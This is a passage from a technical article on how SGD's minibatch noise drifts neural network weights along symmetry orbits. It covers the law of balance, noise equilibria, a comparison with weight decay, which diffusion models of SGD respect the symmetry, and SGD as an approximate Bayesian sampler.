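| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite |

In the model without symmetry, the losses under SGD and simple diffusion differ by an infinite amount at T = 0.5. But in the two-weight network, Ziyin and colleagues find that the expected loss under stochastic gradient flow stays finite at every noise level. Measured by loss, SGD and simple diffusion therefore differ more in the model without symmetry.

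Another natural measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is infinite if one of them puts all its probability where the other puts none. Ziyin and colleagues use it to argue that SGD's stationary distribution, which lies entirely on the line u = w, is infinitely far from one that spreads over the whole plane. But regression without noise in y also gives an infinite divergence, so this measure does not rank the symmetric case above it. If y = x, SGD with a small enough learning rate converges to v = 1 and stays there, while isotropic noise keeps v spread around 1 in a bell curve. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien treat the existence of such a perfect fit as a key feature of SGD on least-squares problems, and allow for a degenerate stationary distribution, such as one concentrated on a single point.

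### Would isotropic noise make ReLU networks untrainable?

In the first version of their paper, Ziyin and colleagues also remarked that ReLU networks would be untrainable if SGD's noise were isotropic. Every ReLU neuron has a rescaling symmetry, so its weights would diffuse away along the orbit. If this were right, the routine training of ReLU networks would be enough to refute the isotropic model.

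Contrary to the remark, wandering weights don't necessarily mean failed training, because moving along an orbit doesn't change what the network computes. In the isotropic model of the two-weight network, uw stays close to 1 however far the weights have wandered. Far out, the noise has a larger effect on uw, but the valley is also steeper, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the variance of uw settles at s²/4 everywhere along the valley. In continuous time, the network would stay trained while its weights diverged.

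Finite steps can break this balance. Full-data gradient descent overshoots the valley floor by more each step once the curvature across the valley, 2(u² + w²), exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1, this happens when u² + w² is greater than 10. The weights get there much sooner when the noise is stronger. Diffusion along the valley floor from (1, 1) takes about 180 steps on average with isotropic kicks of 0.2 per step. With kicks of 0.001 it takes about 7 million steps, and a network could finish training long before then.

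Weight decay also stops the weights from diffusing without limit. If we add a penalty γ(u² + w²) to the loss, the Gibbs density becomes normalisable, so the isotropic model has a stationary distribution. Practitioners' success in training ReLU networks is therefore not evidence against isotropic noise, at least when the noise is weak or there is weight decay.

The two models still disagree when weight decay is added. With the penalty, one SGD step multiplies the gap by (1 − 2ηγ)² − η²g². For γ = 0.01 and the numbers used earlier, the average factor is 0.956, compared with 0.96 without the penalty. The expected gap therefore shrinks to zero slightly faster, halving in 15 to 16 steps. In the isotropic model, the gap keeps fluctuating with a finite spread. An experimenter could tell the two models apart by measuring the gap, even though both networks train successfully.

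### What survives

Symmetries are useful as a probe because they make the disagreement between the models easy to interpret, whether or not the models disagree most there. In the regression example, both the slope of the loss and the noise affect v, so isolating the noise requires knowing the slope accurately. This isn't necessary along the valley of the two-weight network, where the loss has no slope.

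"Essential" is too strong for the same reason that "most" is. In the regression example, the shape of SGD's noise is detectable without a symmetry, for instance in the tails of the distribution of v. Ruling out the isotropic model also doesn't establish stochastic gradient flow, since there could be other kinds of noise that don't push the weights along the orbit.

In the two-weight network, SGD can behave differently on two data sets even when their average losses have the same slope everywhere. Take one data set with y = x and another with y = x + ε. Their average losses are (uw − 1)² and (uw − 1)² + 1, which differ only by a constant. Gradient flow therefore makes the same predictions for both, as does the isotropic diffusion model if s is the same. SGD started at (2, ½) stays there on the first data set, because every example already has zero loss. On the second, it drifts along the valley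 until the two weights are equal.

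## Where does minibatch noise push the weights, and where does the drift stop?

In the two-weight network, minibatch noise shrinks the gap u² − w² until the weights are equal. Noise also moves larger networks along their symmetry orbits, but it doesn't necessarily make the two groups of weights equal in norm. To find where the drift stops, we need a formula for how noise changes a charge.

### The drift law

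In stochastic gradient flow, the weights change in a short time dt by −∇L dt plus a random kick √(TΣ) dW. If the motion were smooth, the chain rule would give the change in a charge C as ∇C · dθ. Brownian kicks require an extra term, because the size of a kick is proportional to √dt and its square is therefore proportional to dt, too large to ignore. Itô's lemma adds this term:

dC = −∇C · ∇L dt + ∇C · √(TΣ) dW + (T/2) Tr[Σ∇²C] dt

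Here ∇²C is the matrix of second derivatives of C, and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix.

The symmetry removes the first two terms, because ∇C is the orbit's direction J, for which J · ∇L = 0 and ΣJ = 0. A covariance matrix and its square root send the same vectors to zero, so the random kicks have no component along J either. This leaves the drift law:

dC/dt = (T/2) Tr[Σ(θ)∇²C(θ)]

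Kicks perpendicular to ∇C can change C because the surfaces on which C is constant are usually curved, and a straight step leaves a curved surface. For example, C = ½‖w‖² is constant on circles. From (3, 4), a kick of length 1 at right angles to (3, 4) leads to (3.8, 3.4) or (2.2, 4.6). Both points have a squared norm of 26, up from 25, so each kick raises C by ½ even though the two kicks average to zero.

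The drift law has no random term, so the current weights determine the rate at which C changes. The weights still move randomly, so this rate can differ between runs, but in each run C follows a smooth curve. If ∇²C has no negative eigenvalues, C never decreases.

Most charges in neural networks are quadratic, with C = ½θᵀAθ for some symmetric matrix A. Then J = Aθ and ∇²C = A, so dC/dt = (T/2) Tr[ΣA]. Ziyin and colleagues leave out the ½ in one formula for C, but their other equations require it. A linear charge, such as the sum of the softmax biases, has no drift because ∇²C is zero.

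In SGD itself, one step changes a quadratic charge C by exactly (η²/2) g_BᵀA g_B, which depends on the minibatch. Where ∇L is zero, the average change is (η²/2S) Tr[ΣA], which is the rate in the drift law multiplied by η, the duration of one step.

### The law of balance

For the rescaling symmetry of a neuron with outgoing weights u and incoming weights w, A has +1 on the diagonal for each weight in u and −1 for each weight in w. The balance gap is twice the charge, so

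d(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²)/dt = T(Tr Σ_u − Tr Σ_w)

Tr Σ_u is the total gradient noise in u, the sum of the gradient variances of its weights, and Tr Σ_w is the same for w, which includes the neuron's bias if it has one. By the law of balance, the group with the noisier gradients gains squared norm relative to the other until the noise in the two groups is equal.

The drift stops because moving along the orbit shifts noise from one group to the other. Doubling u and halving w makes the loss half as sensitive to changes in u and twice as sensitive to changes in w. Tr Σ_u therefore falls to a quarter of its value and Tr Σ_w quadruples. If we multiply u by λ and divide w by λ, the noise in the two groups is equal when

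λ⁴ = Tr Σ_u / Tr Σ_w

In the two-weight network, the gradient for each weight is the other weight times g. At (2, ½), the noise in u is therefore 1/16 of the noise in w, so λ = ½ and the balanced point is (1, 1).

Equal noise coincides with equal norms there because each group has one weight. Suppose the neuron instead has four inputs and one output, with loss (u(w · x) − y)². Let the inputs be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y = 8x₁ + ε, where ε is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The network fits this target best when w points along the first input and u‖w‖ = 8. On this orbit, the noise in u is 4‖w‖² and the noise in w is 16u². The noise in w has an extra factor of 4 because noise in y perturbs all four incoming weights.

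The noise in u and w is equal when ‖w‖ = 2u, which gives u = 2 and ‖w‖ = 4. If the weights start with equal norms, at u = ‖w‖ = √8, the noise is 32 in u and 128 in w. SGD then creates a gap between the norms by shrinking u and growing w.

The paper that introduced the law of balance tested it on a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 20 outputs and 200 hidden neurons. Under SGD, the norms of the two layers became nearly, but not exactly, equal. The two noise terms converged to the same value, as the law predicts.

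### Towards lower total noise

Yang and Ziyin express the drift in terms of the total gradient noise in all the weights, Tr Σ. In the notation used here, their result is

dC/dt = −(T/4) ∇C · ∇Tr Σ(θ)

C falls if the noise increases in the direction of ∇C and rises if the noise decreases in that direction. Either way, the weights drift along the orbit towards lower total noise.

This follows from the drift law. Moving a small distance s along the orbit changes each example's gradient by −s∇²C∇ℓ, so the gradient's squared length changes by −2s∇ℓᵀ∇²C∇ℓ. Averaging over the examples and subtracting the contribution of the mean gradient gives a rate of change of −2 Tr[Σ∇²C] for Tr Σ. C drifts at −T/4 times this rate.

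In the two-weight network, the total noise Tr Σ is Var(g)(u² + w²). Var(g) depends only on the product uw, so it is the same everywhere on an orbit. SGD must therefore move towards the smallest u² + w² on the orbit, where the two weights have equal size. On the valley floor, with Var(g) = 4, the total noise is 17 at (2, ½) and 8 at (1, 1). The formula also gives the same speed as before. Tr Σ changes along the orbit at the rate 2 Var(g)(u² − w²), so the gap shrinks at the rate T Var(g).

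With four inputs, the total noise is 4‖w‖² + 16u². It is 160 when the two norms are equal. Its minimum over points on the orbit with positive u is 128, at u = 2 and ‖w‖ = 4.

Total noise can still rise during training, because SGD also moves between orbits, where the slope of the loss matters. If the two-weight network starts at (0.1, 0.1), its total gradient noise rises from about 0.24 to 8 by the time it reaches (1, 1).

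### Is there always a resting point?

Ziyin and colleagues prove that every orbit has a point where the drift stops. They assume that the loss on each example has a symmetry with direction J = Aθ, where A is a symmetric matrix. Apart from smoothness, they assume nothing about the architecture or the data, and they allow weight decay.

Moving a distance λ along the orbit takes θ to e^{λA}θ. According to the theorem:

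- As λ increases, C never falls and the drift rate dC/dt never rises.
- The drift rate is zero at some λ*, which may be plus or minus infinity.
- Unless the rate is zero along the whole orbit, λ* is unique.

If λ* is finite and unique, the resting point attracts the weights, because C rises before that point and falls beyond it. A point where the drift is zero is called a noise equilibrium.

The proof generalises the argument for rescaling. Moving a distance λ along the orbit multiplies the gradient's component along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ by e^{−λμ}. Noise in directions with positive μ makes C grow, while noise in directions with negative μ makes it fall, so increasing λ weakens the first effect and strengthens the second. If there is noise in both kinds of direction, the two effects are equal at exactly one finite λ.

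For a ReLU neuron, independent noise in the desired outputs normally makes the gradients of both groups noisy, as long as the neuron is active on some of the data and neither u nor w is zero. Neither group can then grow indefinitely while the other shrinks.

If all the noise is in directions with eigenvalues of the same sign, the resting point λ* is infinite. This happens with the scaling symmetry of normalised layers, where A is the identity matrix and noise makes the norm grow without limit unless there is weight decay. The weights can stay finite even when λ* is infinite. For example, if the two-weight network is at u = 2, w = 0, only w has a noisy gradient, and the weights drift along the orbit towards (0, 0).

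The theorem doesn't determine where the weights stop if the network fits every example perfectly. The noise then vanishes along the whole orbit, as in the two-weight network with y = x, so without weight decay the weights stop wherever they are. Ziyin and colleagues consider this exception irrelevant for large language models, because the available training text far exceeds the size of the largest models. The exception is harder to dismiss when a large network trains repeatedly on a small data set, which it may be able to memorise.

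The theorem also considers one orbit at a time, whereas in training the weights keep moving between orbits and the resting point moves with them. Ziyin and colleagues show that C converges to the resting value C* if C* stays fixed and the noise is strong enough. If C* follows Brownian motion, with or without a steady drift, they show only that the distance between C and C* becomes small relative to C*. This result is weaker because C* itself grows without limit, so the absolute distance need not shrink. Neither case covers a resting value that fluctuates within fixed limits, which would be more natural for a trained network.

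### Two-layer linear networks

In a two-layer linear network with output UWx, every entry of UᵀU − WWᵀ is a charge. For all of these charges to be at noise equilibrium, the noise must balance for each hidden neuron and each pair of hidden neurons.

Suppose that the network has found the best linear function, so that its only remaining errors come from noise ε in the desired outputs. Suppose also that ε is independent of the inputs, that both have mean zero, and that there is no weight decay. Ziyin and colleagues show that the resting condition is then

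W Σ̄ₓ Wᵀ = Uᵀ Σ̄_ε U

Σ̄ₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs divided by its trace, and Σ̄_ε is defined the same way for the output noise. The gradient for U depends on the hidden values Wx and the error ε, while the gradient for W depends on the input x and on Uᵀε, the error passed back through U. The condition therefore makes the hidden values, relative to total input variance, match the passed-back errors, relative to total output-noise variance.

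If the inputs are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, and likewise for the output noise, the condition becomes WWᵀ/d_x = UᵀU/d_y, where d_x and d_y are the numbers of inputs and outputs. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the squared norm of W ends up ten times that of U. With four inputs and one output, the condition gives ‖w‖² = 4u², as in the earlier example.

The norms can also differ when there are as many inputs as outputs. Suppose a network must reproduce two uncorrelated inputs with variances 0.4 and 1.6, and the noise has the same variance in both outputs. One resting solution uses a separate hidden neuron for each input, with uw = 1. For an input with variance v, the condition gives u² = √v and w² = 1/√v. The squared norms are then about 2.37 for W and 1.90 for U. W is larger mainly because the weak input needs a large incoming weight to produce enough noise in the gradient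 of its outgoing weight.

When a network has one input, one output and many hidden neurons, the condition also implies that SGD brings u_k u_l − w_k w_l to zero for every pair of neurons k and l. Suppose two neurons start at (u, w) = (3, 1) and (2, −1). They contribute 3x and −2x to the output, which partly cancel. Gradient flow keeps u₁u₂ − w₁w₂ at 7, but SGD with persistent noise shrinks it to zero, and eventually all contributions have the same sign. Ziyin and colleagues call this result rather striking. It relies on mixing neurons, which a ReLU network's symmetry doesn't allow.

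They conclude more generally that SGD, unlike full-data gradient descent, reaches solutions that do not depend on the initial weights. This is too strong for wide linear layers. If U and W satisfy the matrix condition, so do UF and F⁻¹W for any rotation F of the hidden neurons, so the condition determines how the two layers balance but not this rotation. These rotations are the directions that have no charge.

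### Experiments with linear networks

Ziyin and colleagues tested the condition on a linear network with 30 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and 30 outputs. They trained the network to reproduce Gaussian inputs, with noise of variance 1 added to the targets, and tracked ten entries of the difference between the two sides of the condition. Under SGD, all ten moved close to zero and then fluctuated slightly.

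They also repeated the training with different noise covariances, using the same initial weights each time. SGD ended near the predicted solutions, while full-data gradient descent ended more than an order of magnitude away. Both started from the same weights, so initialization cannot explain the difference.

In another series of experiments with 100 inputs, half of the inputs had variance φ and the other half 2 − φ. The two layers had equal norms only at φ = 1, where all the inputs had the same variance. The measurements differed systematically from the theory, but the difference shrank at lower learning rates, as expected if the continuous-time approximation caused it. The network also approached the predicted balance across various learning rates, batch sizes and data dimensions.

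For deeper linear networks, their theory gives a noise equilibrium in which every layer except the first and last is a rotation multiplied by the same number, at least on the directions the network uses. Consider a three-layer network with two inputs and two outputs, where the inputs and output noise are uncorrelated and each have equal variances. Suppose the target stretches one axis by a factor of 8 and leaves the other unchanged. Three identical layers could produce this by each stretching the axes by factors of 2 and 1. But at the noise equilibrium, the middle layer stretches both axes equally, by about 1.65, while the first and last layers each stretch them by about 2.20 and 0.78.

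Ziyin and colleagues trained deep linear networks on the MNIST handwritten digits without weight decay. The norms of the middle layers converged to the same value, whether the layers started with equal norms or with different random ones. The first and last layers ended with different norms. This supports the predicted balance between the middle layers, on data that don't satisfy the theorem's assumption of a linear target with independent noise. But the researchers report only norms for this experiment, and a layer's norm doesn't show whether the layer is a multiple of a rotation.

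### Is the noise equivalent to weight decay?

The argument for symmetries as a probe, first made in 2023, included the claim that this bias of SGD is equivalent to weight decay. Ziyin and colleagues denied in 2024 that the two are equivalent in general. The drift law shows when the equivalence holds.

Weight decay adds γ‖θ‖² to the loss. For a quadratic charge, the drift becomes

dC/dt = −4γC + (T/2) Tr[ΣA]

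Weight decay alone brings every such charge to zero, so it makes the two groups of weights in a rescaling symmetry equal in norm. Noise does the same in the two-weight network. On the valley floor, it shrinks the gap at the same rate as weight decay with γ = T Var(g)/4, which is 0.1 for T = 0.1 and Var(g) = 4. Unlike noise, weight decay also pulls uw below 1.

With four inputs, noise and weight decay have different resting points. The total noise on the orbit is 4‖w‖² + 16u², so noise acts on the gap like a penalty that is four times as strong for u² as for ‖w‖². Weight decay drives the weights to equal norms, where u² + ‖w‖² is 16. Noise drives them to u = 2 and ‖w‖ = 4, where the sum is 20, so SGD can move away from the solution with the smallest norm. In normalised layers, noise increases the norm while weight decay reduces it.

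If both are present, the resting point lies in between. For the neuron with four inputs, ignoring the slight effect of weight decay on the function the network learns, it is at

‖w‖²/u² = (γ + 4T)/(γ + T)

With γ = 0.0001 and a batch size of 128, this ratio is about 3.7 at a learning rate of 0.1, close to the noise balance of 4, and about 1.2 at a learning rate of 0.001, close to the weight-decay balance of 1. The same weight decay can therefore be negligible or dominant, depending on the learning rate.

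Ziyin and colleagues observed this difference in the experiment with 100 inputs. Full-data gradient descent with weight decay always led to equal norms, while SGD with a weight decay of 0.0001 stayed close to the unequal norms predicted from noise alone.

Weight decay is one case of a loss with only an approximate symmetry. More generally, they add a term ζℓ₂(θ) that doesn't have the symmetry and doesn't vary between examples. The drift then stops where the pull of this term along the orbit equals the push from the noise:

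ζ∇ℓ₂ · Aθ = (T/2) Tr[ΣA]

If ζ is small, the weights settle near the noise equilibrium of the exact symmetry. If ζ is large, they settle near a minimum of the full loss, displaced by an amount proportional to T. A slightly broken symmetry therefore doesn't remove the drift, but an experimenter must also know the slope of ℓ₂ to predict where the drift stops.

### How long does the drift take?

On the valley floor of the two-weight network, the gap shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in roughly S/(η² Var(g)) steps. The learning rate is squared because lowering it both weakens the noise and makes each step cover less time. Near (1, 1), the distance from the valley floor shrinks by the same factor in about 1/(4η) steps, regardless of the batch size. The table compares the two step counts for Var(g) = 4 and a batch size of 128, using the continuous-time rates. The last column converts the steps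 for the gap into passes through a data set of 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST's training set.

| Learning rate η | Steps to approach the valley floor | Steps to shrink the gap | Passes through the data to shrink the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3,200 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 320,000 | 680 |
| 0.001 | 250 | 32 million | 68,000 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary training run could come close to the noise equilibrium. At 0.001, a run of 100,000 steps would shrink the gap to that equilibrium by only about 0.3%, so the final weights would be almost exactly where gradient flow predicts.

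The claim that SGD and gradient flow differ at any noise level holds for their long-run limits if the gradient noise persists, but over a fixed number of steps, the difference in the gap shrinks in proportion to η² when η is small. Ziyin and colleagues distinguish a fast-equilibrium phase, in which the weights stay near the noise equilibrium from early in training, from a slow-equilibrium phase, in which the drift becomes noticeable only after the loss has reached a minimum.

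The times in the table also assume that the noise stays constant. If the standard deviation of the errors in the two-weight network were 0.1 instead of 1, Var(g) would be 0.04 and each time for the gap would be a hundred times longer. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is 320,000 steps. A network whose errors keep shrinking may therefore drift mostly early in training, while its errors are still large.

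## Which diffusion models of SGD pass the symmetry test?

Minibatch noise has no component along a symmetry orbit. It moves the weights along the orbit only indirectly, because straight steps leave a curved surface. In many continuous-time models of SGD, the noise does have a component along the orbit, and a short calculation shows which models these are.

### The zero-noise condition

If J(θ) is the direction of a symmetry orbit at θ, SGD's own noise covariance satisfies Σ(θ)J(θ) = 0. A model that replaces this noise with noise of covariance M(θ) must therefore satisfy

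M(θ)J(θ) = 0 at every θ.

The easiest number to check is JᵀMJ, the variance of the model's noise along J. It is zero exactly when MJ is zero, because M is a covariance matrix and has no negative eigenvalues. If the model's noise term is √(TM) dW, the noise adds variance to the charge C at the rate T·JᵀMJ, which is zero in stochastic gradient flow.

Each independent symmetry direction lowers the highest possible rank of M by one. A ReLU network with 1,000 weights and 50 hidden neurons has at least 50 such directions, so the rank of Σ(θ) is at most 950. Any model with full-rank noise therefore fails the test. In *Law of Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) consider the crucial difference between SGD and the simple Langevin model to be that SGD's noise covariance depends on the weights and generally has low rank when there are symmetries.

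### Six kinds of noise in the two-weight network

In the two-weight network with output uwx, J is (u, −w). With the data used before, where y equals x plus noise of variance 1, the valley floor is uw = 1. SGD's noise covariance Σ there has rows 4(w², uw) and 4(uw, u²). The entries of ΣJ are 4(w²u − uw·w) = 0 and 4(uw·u − u²w) = 0, so Σ passes the symmetry test.

The table gives the same calculation for five other models. The constants s, c and σ are positive, as are u and w.

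| Noise model | Covariance M | JᵀMJ on the valley floor | Value at (2, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, isotropic | s² times the identity | s²(u² + w²) | 4.25s² |
| Constant, fitted at (1, 1) | 4 in every entry | 4(u − w)² | 9 |
| Isotropic, scaled by the loss | cL times the identity | c(u² + w²) | 4.25c |
| Heavy-tailed, independent for each weight | infinite | infinite; the noise along J has scale σ(u^α + w^α)^(1/α) | scale 2.5σ for α = 1 |
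| Shaped like the local Hessian | c∇²L | 0 | 0 |
| SGD's own | Σ(θ) | 0 | 0 |

Ziyin and colleagues compare SGD only with the first model. The other entries follow from the models' definitions and do not come from the papers that proposed the models.

*Noise scaled by the loss* behaves much like constant isotropic noise, which makes the weights wander along the valley without limit. The loss is 1 everywhere on the valley floor, so the noise is equally strong all along it. A stationary density for this model would have to be proportional to L^(−1 − 2/(cT)), which depends only on uw, so its integral over the infinitely long valley diverges. If y equals x, the noise vanishes on the valley floor, as SGD's does, but everywhere else it still has a component along J. Ziyin and colleagues also object more directly to tying the noise to the loss. In one-weight regression, the slope of the loss and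 the noise don't determine each other, because the slope depends on the averages of x² and xy, while the noise depends on how much x² and xy vary between examples.

*A constant covariance* passes at the point where it was fitted but fails elsewhere. How it fails depends on where it was fitted. If it was fitted at (1, 1), every kick changes both weights by the same amount, so weights that start equal stay equal. But if the weights start at (2, ½), the gap u² − w² moves randomly, and its average doesn't shrink.

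If the covariance was fitted at (2, ½), the noise variance is 1 for u and 16 for w, so the average gap falls at a constant rate of 15T. This rate is correct at (2, ½), but in SGD the drift slows as the weights approach balance. At T = 0.1, the average gap in the constant-covariance model reaches zero after 2.5 units of time and then keeps falling.

A constant covariance can also fail for reasons unrelated to symmetry. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) gives an example in which the noise grows with the weights and can make SGD diverge. A model with constant noise cannot reproduce this divergence.

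*Heavy-tailed noise* produces occasional very large kicks. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) measured gradient noise in fully connected and convolutional networks trained on images and found it far from Gaussian. They modeled it with α-stable distributions, which are Gaussian for α = 2 and have infinite variance for smaller α. In their equation, each weight receives independent noise with the same α and scale. Such noise can move the weights any distance along the valley, and the loss doesn't pull them back.

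The model fails because its kicks to u and w are independent, not because they are heavy-tailed. On the valley floor, SGD's noise is proportional to the product of two Gaussian variables, x and the error in y. Its fourth moment is three times that of a Gaussian with the same variance, yet it has no component along J. The symmetry test therefore can't determine whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed, which *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes as still under discussion. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, prove that the method Şimşekli and colleagues used to measure the tails can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian.

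*Hessian-shaped noise* has covariance proportional to the Hessian ∇²L, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On the valley floor, Σ is twice the Hessian, so this model gives the right drift there with c = 2. More generally, under squared error, Σ is proportional to the Hessian at the best fit if the errors there are independent of the inputs and have the same variance in every output.

Away from the valley floor, the Hessian fails the test. With the Hessian as M, JᵀMJ equals c at (2, ¼). It is negative where uw is greater than 1, so the Hessian isn't a covariance matrix there. The Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute built from the first derivatives of the network's output, passes everywhere because the output doesn't change along the orbit.

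According to Li and colleagues, a 2019 analysis by Zhu and others assumed that the noise covariance was aligned with the Hessian but constant. This model, like any other with constant covariance, fails the symmetry test away from the point where the Hessian was computed.

### Passing the condition is not enough

To pass the symmetry test, a diffusion model must have no noise along J and must also give the right drift, (T/2)Tr[M∇²C]. A model that meets only the first condition can still move the weights to the wrong place.

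SGD brings the neuron with four inputs and one output to rest where the norm of the incoming weights is twice the outgoing weight, ‖w‖ = 2u. Removing the component of the noise along J makes the isotropic model pass the zero-noise condition at every point, but there is still more noise in the four incoming weights than in the single outgoing one everywhere on the orbit. If the original noise had variance s² per unit of time in each direction, u² − ‖w‖² falls at a rate between 2s² and 4s² at every point, so the repaired model has no resting point and ‖w‖ grows without limit.

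Hessian-shaped noise has a subtler problem, which appears in networks with several outputs. For a two-layer linear network UWx at its best fit, SGD's resting condition is WΣ̄ₓWᵀ = UᵀΣ̄_εU, where the barred matrices are the input and output-noise covariances divided by their traces. Noise in the desired outputs only adds a constant to the average loss, so it doesn't affect the Hessian. Repeating the derivation with noise proportional to the Hessian replaces Σ̄_ε with the identity matrix divided by the number of outputs d_y:

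WΣ̄ₓWᵀ = UᵀU/d_y

The two conditions agree if the output noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every output. Suppose instead that a network must reproduce two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, and that the noise has variance 0.4 in the first output and 1.6 in the second. With a separate hidden neuron for each input, the two models predict these squared weights:

| Neuron for | SGD's own noise | Hessian-shaped noise |
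|---|---|---|
| the less noisy output | w² = 0.63, u² = 1.58 | w² = 1, u² = 1 |
| the noisier output | w² = 1.26, u² = 0.79 | w² = 1, u² = 1 |

The linear-network experiments in the 2024 paper on noise equilibria are evidence against Hessian-shaped noise, though the paper does not discuss it. Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD's resting point changed with the output-noise covariance, whereas Hessian-shaped noise would have led to the same balance every time.

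### SGD as a sampler from a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference seeks a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, rather than a single best setting. This distribution, called the posterior, describes how plausible each setting is given the data. If the loss is a negative log-probability per example, the posterior after N examples is proportional to exp(−N·L(θ)), where L includes a term for prior beliefs about the weights. Sampling from the posterior takes a lot of computation for large models.

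Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, propose a cheap substitute. With a constant learning rate, SGD never comes to rest but keeps moving around a minimum, so one can treat the weights it visits as samples. They make the following assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian, with a constant covariance Σ near the minimum.
- The steps are small enough for a differential equation to describe them.
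- The loss is quadratic there, and its Hessian A is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction.
- Σ has full rank.

The stationary distribution is then Gaussian, and its covariance V satisfies VA + AV = TΣ. Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this distribution to the posterior. For D weights, this gives

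T = 2D/(N·Tr Σ)

For example, the one-weight regression problem has A = 2 and Σ = 4 at its minimum, so V = T. The posterior variance is 1/(2N), and the formula makes V equal to it, which gives a learning rate of 0.0005 for 1,000 examples and a batch size of 1. Mandt and colleagues found that predicted covariances closely matched measured ones for linear regression on wine-quality data.

An exact continuous symmetry violates two of the assumptions, because there is no curvature or noise along the orbit. The equation for V then doesn't determine the spread in that direction. Mandt and colleagues mention that adding a little isotropic noise would restore full rank. With a symmetry, however, the equation would then have no solution, because along the orbit its left side is zero and its right side is positive, and the weights would diffuse in that direction. The theory therefore doesn't cover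 networks with rescaling symmetries, but this doesn't count against using it for regression.

Ziyin and colleagues conclude that using SGD to approximate the posterior may be fundamentally inappropriate when the loss has symmetries. In the two-weight network with weight decay, for example, the posterior covers the whole plane but SGD ends up on the line u = w, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is infinite in both directions.

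This result applies to the models they solve, in which each factor is a single number. For neurons with several incoming or outgoing weights, they prove only that the ratio of the two norms ends up within bounds. The resting ratio generally depends on the network's current errors, which keep fluctuating, so the gap can fluctuate too. The drift law alone doesn't confine such a network to a set of zero volume, and the divergence could be finite.

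An infinite divergence also doesn't show how different the predictions are. Suppose a little extra noise spreads SGD's weights across the line in a bell curve, and the posterior across the line is a bell curve a thousand times wider. The divergence from SGD to the posterior, which Mandt and colleagues minimise, is then only about 6.4, while the divergence from the posterior to SGD is about 500,000.

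Predictions depend only on uw. For large N, the posterior variance of uw is about 1/(2N). Under stochastic gradient flow with small T, it is about T(u² + w²), which is 2T at balance. The two variances agree if T = 1/(4N), or 0.00025 for 1,000 examples. SGD can therefore reproduce the uncertainty about the network's predictions while capturing none of the uncertainty about the individual weights. Ziyin and colleagues also say that SGD is a good Bayesian sampler only at a small learning rate. By their formula, the most likely value of uw falls from 1 to about 0.80 at T = 0.1.

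These calculations assume that the weights have reached balance, which can take a long time. At T = 0.00025 and a batch size of 1, the distance from the valley floor shrinks by a factor of e in about 1,000 steps, but the gap takes 4 million steps to shrink by the same factor. A shorter run samples around one point on the orbit, and which point depends on the initial weights. The variance of uw is more than twice as large at (2, ½) as at (1, 1), so a learning rate tuned for one point is wrong for the other.

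Ziyin and colleagues suggest that those who still want to use SGD in this way first remove the symmetries from the loss, but they leave this to future research. The symmetry is easy to remove in the two-weight network. Fixing w at 1 and training only u leaves a one-weight regression, where the assumptions of Mandt and colleagues hold approximately at small T.

### How closely does stochastic gradient flow follow SGD?

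Stochastic gradient flow passes the symmetry test by construction because it uses Σ(θ). In the two-weight network, it also gives nearly the right speed along the valley.

The general approximation theorems provide weaker support because they cover only a fixed stretch of training time, as *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (2022) notes. For example, *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines an order-α approximation as one whose error is at most Kη^α, where K may depend on how long training lasts. Claims about noise equilibria and Bayesian sampling concern the long run, so they need separate support.

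Experiments are difficult because simulating the equation directly requires the full gradient and the noise covariance at many tiny steps. In 2021, Li and colleagues introduced SVAG, a method that requires less computation. It replaces each SGD step with l smaller steps of size η/l. For each small step, it draws two independent minibatches and adds their gradients with weights (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2.

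For l = 5, these weights are 2 and −1. They add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, and their squares add up to 5, so the noise variance is five times as large. Five small steps together have the same average gradient and noise as one SGD step, apart from changes in the gradient along the way. The method is ordinary SGD for l = 1 and approaches stochastic gradient flow as l grows, without reducing η. Both gradients are perpendicular to the orbit, so SVAG satisfies the zero-noise condition for every l.

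Li and colleagues trained a residual network with batch normalisation to classify CIFAR-10 images, with l between 1 and 32. At a batch size of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves for larger l closely followed SGD's. At a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, they converged to a curve different from SGD's. The noise level T is 0.00625 in both cases, so stochastic gradient flow is the same equation for both runs and passes the symmetry test equally well in both, but it describes only the first run well.

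Stochastic gradient flow is less accurate for large batches because SGD takes finite steps. The expected squared length of an SGD step is η²(N̂ + G), where N̂ is the total variance of the minibatch gradient and G is the squared length of the average gradient. Stochastic gradient flow accounts only for η²N̂. A larger batch reduces N̂ but not G, so the omitted term becomes a larger share of the total.

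Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem for networks in which normalisation makes the loss independent of the scale of the weights, assuming that training with weight decay has reached an equilibrium. If G is then larger than N̂, SGD and its continuous-time model must differ by more than a factor of √2 in at least one of the squared norm of the weights, the squared gradient and the noise. They also derive a limit on the linear scaling rule. For instance, if N̂ is nine times G at a batch size of 128, multiplying the batch size and learning rate by more than 20 must change at least one of these quantities by more than a factor of √2.

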